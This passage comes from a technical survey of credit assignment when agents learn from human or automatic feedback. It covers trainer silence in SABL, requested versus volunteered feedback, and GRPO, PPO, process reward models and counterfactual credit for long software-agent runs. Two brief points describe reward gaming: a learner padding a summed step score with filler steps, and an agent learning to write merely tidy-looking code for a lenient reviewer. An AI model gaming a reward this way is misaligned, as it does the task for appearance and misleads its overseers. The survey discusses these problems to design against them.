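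Loftin and colleagues' first method, SABL, describes a trainer's habits with two numbers. The trainer stays silent with probability $\mu^+$ after an action that looks right and $\mu^-$ after one that looks wrong, and misjudges the action with probability $\varepsilon$. The probability of silence is then

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^-$$

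The table uses an error rate of 5% and assumes that the action was equally likely to be right or wrong before the trainer had a chance to respond.

| Trainer's habit | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance the action was wrong, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Mostly praises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 86% |
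| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 14% |

A learner usually doesn't know the trainer's habits in advance, so the second method, I-SABL, infers them. Once praise and punishment have shown which action is right in some situations, the program can check how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions in those situations. It then uses that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere.

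In the user studies, the dog had to learn which way to run to chase off rats approaching from twelve points, with a new rat every two seconds. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% for a method that ignored silence and 19% for one that counted silence as zero. In a second study, with dog trainers only, it did so in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL.

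Tests with simulated trainers in a grid task showed how much a wrong assumption can slow learning. The table gives the average number of steps the learner took to identify the right policy out of 192.

| Trainer's habit | Infers the habit (I-SABL) | Knows the habit | Assumes responses to both | Assumes the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly praises | 69 | 65 | 153 | usually failed |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 51 | 191 | usually failed |

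I-SABL needed only about 15 explicit signals from the trainer who mostly punished, because it counted silence as approval once most of its actions were right.

This reasoning holds only if the trainer had time to respond. Suppose a trainer can praise only one correct decision in 25, as in Bowling, and never praises a wrong one. The trainer is then silent after 96% of right decisions and all wrong ones, so silence raises the probability of a mistake only from 50% to 51%. A program that treated 25 silent decisions as independent evidence about the same behaviour would calculate a 74% probability that the behaviour was wrong, even though the trainer might just have looked away for a second. Slowing the agent gives the trainer more time to respond and makes silence more informative. Peng and colleagues' dog used SABL, so it could benefit from both effects.

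Trainers' habits can also change. A trainer who praises every correct action at first and then stops will appear to disapprove of a dog that has learned the task. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SABL can't handle this change.

### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

A direct question removes some of the doubt about what a teacher's silence means, but it may come at the wrong moment. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies in which people gave feedback to robots that worked with them. The studies most often measured how much feedback people gave. Only one looked at its timing, and two at whether it was correct.

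The researchers then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted the contents of crates while a humanoid robot carried crates around them. They answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate delivered to a conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they wanted.

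| | Requested | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |

The extra questions didn't noticeably increase mental effort, but volunteered answers matched people's reported feelings of safety much more closely than requested ones did. There was also weak evidence that volunteered answers better reflected how close the robot had come to hitting the participant. Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people who were asked responded to what had just happened, even though the worrying moment had come earlier.

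The comparison has several weaknesses. The question appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged a thumbs-up. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so its distance was arguably always "sufficient". The researchers excluded four people who gave no feedback, which would make the volunteered condition look better if most of them were in that condition. The robot didn't learn from the answers, so the experiment measured the quality of the feedback but not its effect on learning.

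The questions also followed a fixed schedule. A robot that asked when it was unsure, or just after a near miss, might do better. Until somebody tests this, it seems sensible to let people volunteer feedback even if the robot also asks for it.

### Tasks that can't wait, and mistakes the agent doesn't suspect

Peng and colleagues' dog could stand still for two seconds without affecting its task. They left physical robots, which often can't wait, for later work. A simulator can freeze the Mountain Car and keep its momentum, but a real car that stopped for feedback would lose the speed it needs to climb the hill. Holding each action for two seconds instead of 150 milliseconds would also change the task, because the car could switch actions far less often.

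Even when a robot can move slowly, its slow behaviour may not show what it will do at full speed. An arm that carries a full glass at a quarter of its normal speed may never spill, so the teacher's approval is weak evidence about the same movement at normal speed. It is better to record the arm at full speed and slow down the recording. The teacher then judges the real behaviour, although the correction comes too late to prevent a spill in that run, and the arm can't go back to the same instant and try again.

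An agent that chooses which decisions the teacher reviews tends to leave out mistakes that it is confident were good decisions. If it considers "good" and "bad" equally likely, a reliable answer provides one bit of information. If it is 99% sure that the decision was good, the expected information falls to 0.08 bits, so a method that selects informative questions will rarely ask about that decision, even when the agent is wrong.

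Amir and colleagues created a mistake of this kind by first training a Pac-Man student without power pellets, which let the player eat ghosts for extra points. By the time the pellets were added, the student had learned to give them little weight, and it never discovered how to use them without advice. With a teacher, it improved quickly. Because the pellets were new to the student, asking for attention in unfamiliar states was more useful than in the earlier tests, but asking in important states still worked best.

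Random checks can find mistakes that flagging misses, but slowly. In the example with 1,000 decisions, five mistakes lie outside the group flagged as both important and uncertain. If the robot uses four of the 20 judgements on decisions chosen at random from the whole run, the teacher will see one of those five mistakes about once every 50 runs. A teacher who sometimes watches a whole run and can interrupt at any point might notice one of them much sooner, if its effects are visible.

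## One verdict on a language-model agent's long run

A language-model agent that fixes software works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as a search or an edit, and the computer sends back the result. When the agent submits its work, a program runs the project's tests and returns a single pass or fail. Most research on assigning credit to decisions in such runs relies on automatic verdicts like this one. A human reviewer can give far fewer verdicts but can also explain what went wrong.

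### How long the runs are

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and lists typical run lengths. The model chooses its text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a learner can give credit to single tokens or to whole turns.

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problem | 1 | 200–800 |
| Simulated shopping or housework | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
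| Using websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Fixing software | 20 to over 100 | 100,000 to over 500,000 |

In one software set-up that Zhang cites, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The token figure may be a limit rather than an average, because some of these models can take in at most 131,000 tokens at once. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 455,362 turns in 9,600 training runs, or about 47 per run. After training with various methods, their agents averaged 82 to 117 turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

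A person couldn't supply verdicts as fast as this training uses them. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for over 100 rounds, with 3,000 runs per round at first and 1,000 later. At five minutes per run, a reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours to judge them all. The automatic tests in Cui and colleagues' training took about nine seconds per run.

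### How PPO and GRPO spread the verdict

PPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability. It also trains a critic alongside the policy and uses generalised advantage estimation to give each token its own credit. Suppose the critic estimates a run's chance of passing at 60% until turn 11, when the agent deletes a file it needs, and at 10% from then on. The run fails. With λ = 0, turn 11 gets a credit of −0.5, the last turn gets −0.1 and the others get zero. With λ = 1, the ten turns before the deletion get the same credit as the deletion itself, −0.6, and the later turns get −0.1.

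Either way, accurate credit requires an accurate critic. Zhang says such a critic is notoriously difficult to train for language models, because it has to turn thousands of tokens into one reliable number.

GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, has no critic. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each run's result $R_i$ with the group's average $\bar R$:

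$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's results. Every token in run $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. If an agent tries to fix a bug four times and succeeds once, the average result is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

| Run | What the agent did | Result | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read an irrelevant file, found the faulty file, fixed the bug | 1 | +1.73 |
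| 2 | Found the faulty file, fixed the bug, broke another feature | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Found the faulty file, made the wrong change | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.58 |

Run 2 contains the same correct fix as run 1, but GRPO makes the fix more likely because of run 1 and less likely because of run 2. Averaged over the runs in which each step occurred, the credit is still positive for the fix (+0.58) and for finding the faulty file (+0.19). But it is highest for reading the irrelevant file (+1.73), because the agent read it only in the successful run. As with the totals for whole episodes, more runs will correct this if the agent reads the file in some runs but not others.

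If every run in a group gets the same result, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. An agent that passes a task 5% of the time will fail every run in about 60% of groups of ten.

Even so, this crude credit works surprisingly well. Golubev and colleagues started with a model that solved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it to copy its own successful runs raised this to 20%, and a variant of GRPO then raised it to 39%. That last stage used only the final verdict and a penalty for very long runs. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists results for ALFWorld, a text-based household where the agent does chores such as heating food. With a small model, GRPO succeeded 78% of the time and PPO 54%. With a larger model the gap was only three points. PPO's critic, which could in principle give every token its own credit, was therefore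 no advantage here.

The choice of runs to learn from also affects the credit. Some researchers discard runs that exceed the length limit, because the verdicts on those runs seem unreliable. Golubev and colleagues found that many of these runs were stuck in a loop. Discarding them removed the agent's penalty for looping, which could make it loop more often.

It is hard to say how much difficulty a longer run adds. Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but also explains that no fixed multiplier exists. In the earlier example with a hundred equally important decisions, the learner did need about a hundred times as many episodes as for a single decision. But if only three of the hundred turns affect the result, the other 97 add no noise to the verdict, and the difficulty is mostly in finding out which three matter.

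### Trying again from the middle of a run

A critic estimates how likely a run is to pass from a given point, but the learner can also measure this. Kazemnejad and colleagues' VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, has the model write several new endings from an intermediate point in a solution. The share that reach the right answer replaces the critic's estimate. If six of nine endings are right when they start before a step, but only one of nine is right when they start after it, the step was probably a mistake.

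Smaller effects take many more endings to detect. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, the learner needs about 200 endings from each side of the step to put the difference two standard errors from zero.

VinePPO did better than PPO on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Maths suits the method because the model can restart from the text it has already written. Restarting a software agent at turn 30 also requires restoring the files, the running processes and anything else the agent has changed. Assigning credit in a single run would also take a lot of computation, because nine endings from each of 64 turns make 576 partial runs, or roughly the work of 290 full ones.

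A *process reward model* avoids repeating this work by learning to score steps. Its training labels can come from the same kind of sampling. Math-Shepherd, an early example, labels a step as correct if enough new endings sampled from that step reach the right answer.

The labels can also come from people. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023), people labelled about 800,000 steps in maths solutions written by a language model. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose the best of many solutions to each test problem. Its choices were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a reward model trained only on final answers, although the two models learned from different solutions. The experiment did not test whether step scores would train a better agent.

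If a solution's value is the sum of its step scores, the learner can raise it by adding filler. Suppose a solution has nine steps that score 0.9 and one fatal error that scores 0.1, for a total of 8.2. Ten filler steps at 0.9 each would raise the total to 17.2 without improving the answer. Cheng and colleagues' PURE therefore values a solution by its worst remaining step, so the value stays at 0.1 however much filler the model adds.

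For agents, sampling new endings often takes too much compute, even for making training labels. AgentPRM instead trains its step scores by temporal-difference learning, and Zhang reports that it needed about an eighth of the samples. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores software runs against checklists written for each task and combines these scores with the test result. In Cui and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Verified, it solved 60.5% of the problems, while GRPO solved 58.2%.

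### Giving each turn its own credit

GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, finds states that different runs share and compares the results of the different actions taken there. On ALFWorld, it raised the small model's success rate from 78% to 91%. On SWE-bench Verified, it reached 58.4%, almost the same as GRPO. Cui and colleagues point out that a software project can be in so many states that runs rarely share one. A simulated kitchen has only a few rooms and objects, so the same states recur often.

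Cui and colleagues measure progress inside each run instead. Their program keeps a second copy of the project, repeats each of the agent's edits there and runs the tests after every one. This happens while the agent carries on working, so it adds only about two seconds per run. The program then gives the current state of the project a score:

$$\Phi = 0.2\,\big(p - \text{penalty}\big) + 0.05\,n$$

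Here $p$ is the share of the failing tests that the agent has fixed, and $n$ measures how many of the relevant files it has found and read. The penalty applies only if the agent has broken something that worked. It equals 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that now fail.

A turn's credit is the change in $\Phi$ during that turn, plus a small, fading share of later changes. An edit that repairs two of four failing tests raises $\Phi$ by 0.10. Breaking one of 200 working tests lowers it by about 0.02, and repairing that test restores the 0.02, so the agent gains nothing by breaking code and then fixing it.

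The program adds this credit to the run's advantage, which compares its final verdict with the average of the other runs. If one of four runs passes, each failed run has an advantage of −0.33. The correct fix in run 2 earns +0.20 for repairing all the failing tests, so its total is −0.13. The learner still penalizes the fix, but less than the rest of the run.

This method solved 63.8% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified and took 82 turns on average, compared with 58.2% and 114 turns for GRPO. Removing the credit for test results lowered the success rate to 60.7%, and removing the credit for finding files lowered it to 62.0%. The method needs a list of relevant files taken from a known solution and tests that exist before the agent starts, and many tasks that people give to agents come with neither.

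Huo and colleagues assign credit using the environment's replies. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and a reply such as "You open" counts as +1. Several fruitless actions in a row bring a further penalty. The program turns these scores into a weight that multiplies each turn's return. Trained this way, the small model succeeded 95% of the time on ALFWorld, the best result in the comparison. On a simulated shopping site it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 79% for GraphGPO, which credits actions for shortening the path to success.

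If a failed run has a return of zero, multiplying by weights leaves every turn's return at zero, so the good turns in it get no credit. *TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its method is for models that read a long document in pieces and update their notes after each one. It scores each update by the probability the same model assigns to those notes when given only the relevant passages, then multiplies that score by the final result, so every update in a failed run scores zero.

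CARL updates the policy only at the decisions where the agent was most uncertain. Zhang reports that it matched full training with 72% fewer updates. But as in the Pac-Man experiments, the uncertain decisions may not be the important ones.

### Having a model review the run afterwards

A language model can also read the finished run and comment on each decision. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026) turns such comments into numbers with a method called RICL. For each step, a second model reads everything that happened from that step on and writes advice. RICL then adds the advice to the agent's instructions and measures how the probability of each action changes.

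Suppose an agent without a key stands in a corridor with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right end. It would go left with a probability of 25%. The second model's input shows that the agent reached the door and couldn't open it, so the model outputs advice to fetch the key first. With this advice, the probability of going left triples to 75%, and the probability of going right falls by two thirds to 25%. Going left therefore gets a positive advantage and going right a negative one.

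The researchers prove that any such change in probabilities matches the advantage under some reward function. This gives the method a mathematical basis, but it doesn't show that the credit is right, which depends on whether it fits the task's real reward. Bad advice also changes the probabilities, so by the same theorem there is a reward function under which that advice was good.

The corridor task tests this directly, because the researchers could calculate the exact advantage of every action. RICL was about 100 times as sample-efficient as Monte Carlo estimates, but the corridor favours a language model, which has already learned that keys open doors. In four simple grid worlds, training on RICL's credit reached about the same final performance as standard reinforcement learning with far fewer samples. Neither test shows how well a model would find the mistake in a 64-turn software run,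 where its general knowledge may not include the cause.

### When a score is evidence of credit

These methods all produce a number for each step, but the numbers mean different things. Zhang defines the credit of an action as a comparison. Restore the exact state in which the agent acted, try the action $a$ and an alternative $a'$, and let both runs continue in the same way:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{same state},\, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{same state},\, a']$$

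Zhang proves that the average difference between such pairs is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Both branches must use the same policy afterwards, and the same time limit and method of judging the result. $\Delta$ also depends on the alternative, so an edit may look excellent compared with leaving the bug alone but poor compared with the agent's usual edit. If the program draws the alternative from the agent's own policy, $\Delta$ is the advantage.

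"The same state" is hard to restore. Giving a model its earlier text again doesn't always reproduce the state it was in when it wrote that text, and it doesn't undo changes to a website. Zhang recommends running identical branches several times to see how much they differ by chance.

Unless we restore the state, we may not even be able to tell from a text log whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small counterexample, adapted here. An agent looks after a server that is frozen half the time. The agent can see this in a screenshot, but the log keeps only text. The agent restarts the server whenever it is frozen and otherwise leaves it alone, and every run passes. The table shows two worlds that would produce the same logs.

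| Server | What the agent did | World 1: restart | World 1: leave alone | World 2: restart | World 2: leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | restarted it | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Running | left it alone | pass | pass | fail | pass |

In world 1, restarting is always safe and a frozen server needs it. Compared with leaving the server alone, restarting raises the chance of passing by ½ on average. In world 2, a frozen server recovers by itself and restarting a running one loses data, so restarting lowers the chance by ½ on average. The logs contain only the two combinations that the agent tried, and both pass in both worlds, so neither a person nor a language model can tell the worlds apart from such logs, however many there are.

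Saving the screenshots wouldn't be enough either. The agent never left a frozen server alone, so the screenshots couldn't show whether the run would have passed if it had. The same problem arose with the Bowling player who added spin only when throwing from the left. Someone could settle this by restoring a frozen server, leaving it alone and seeing whether the run passes.

By this standard, VinePPO comes closest on maths problems, since it restarts from the same text. Cui and colleagues' program reproduces real states of the project, but it measures only how the agent's edits affected the tests and doesn't try alternatives. GiGPO compares different actions in matching states, which is sound only if the states do match and nothing outside the record influenced the agent's choice. RICL's advice and the checklist scores are a model's opinion of what mattered. Zhang calls such scores proxies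 until somebody checks them against restored states. A proxy can still be useful for training, as the results on ALFWorld and SWE-bench Verified show, but better training alone doesn't prove that the credit went to the right steps.

Zhang also checked how 42 of the papers reported their experiments. Forty compared their method with one that gives every decision in a run the same credit, but only 19 used the same model, data and computing budget for both. Ten repeated the training to see how much the results varied, and 21 gave no measure of uncertainty. An improvement of two percentage points from a single training run could easily be luck.

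### What a human reviewer can add

In this section, only Lightman and colleagues used human judgements of steps. The agents all learned from software tests, answer keys or simulated worlds. This matters because a test applies the same standard to every run. A reviewer's random errors would only make the agent need more runs, as with the misread facial expressions, but a reviewer who tends to pass tidy-looking code would teach the agent to write tidy-looking code.

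Labelling every turn would give the learner much more information about each run. At 20 seconds per turn, a 64-turn run takes about 21 minutes, so one person could label around 22 runs in an eight-hour day. A process reward model could learn from these labels and score the rest. As with other reward models, its scores may be unreliable if training leads the agent into behaviour that nobody has labelled.

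Reviewers would also have to decide how much hindsight to use. Suppose a bug report names the wrong folder and the agent spends turn 5 searching there. A reviewer who knows where the bug was may mark the search as a mistake, even though it was sensible at the time. Zhang separates bad decisions from missing information and from reasonable exploration, and notes that most current methods don't. Hiding the final result from reviewers would make their labels fairer to the agent, but they might then miss a mistake whose effects appeared only at the end.

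A written comment takes less time than 64 labels and can still point to particular turns. If a reviewer fails run 2 and writes, "The fix was right, but you broke the export when you tidied up," a language model could search the log and find the fix at turn 22 and the tidying at turn 41. The learner could then give the first a positive credit and the second a negative one, instead of −0.58 for everything. RICL suggests instead adding the comment to the agent's instructions at each turn and seeing which choices change. Its experiments used only advice written by a model, so it isn't known how well this would work with comments from people.

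Such a system can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own check. The model may pick the wrong turn, perhaps an earlier tidy-up that did no harm. If the program shows the reviewer turn 41, they can confirm in a few seconds whether their comment referred to it. The reviewer may also be wrong about the cause. The program can test this by restoring the project to its state before turn 41, leaving out the tidying and letting the agent finish. If the export is still broken, something else broke it, possibly the fix that the reviewer praised.

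A comment about two turns also leaves the other 62 unjudged. As with a trainer's silence, it is safest to treat the lack of comment as no evidence about those turns.

Comments are also harder to match to decisions when the agent's reasoning isn't in the log. Suppose the reviewer writes, "You should have tested the export." If the agent wrote at turn 30 that the tests were slow and it would skip them, the comment clearly refers to that turn. Without such a note, the log shows only that the agent never ran the tests. The agent may have decided against testing at any point after the fix, or may never have considered it.

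Restoring a state and trying a different action doesn't require the agent's reasoning, but somebody still has to choose which turn to test. With 50 attempts for each of two actions, testing one turn takes 100 partial runs, and testing all 64 takes 6,400. A reviewer who can narrow the search to three turns reduces the total to 300, even without knowing which of the three caused the failure.
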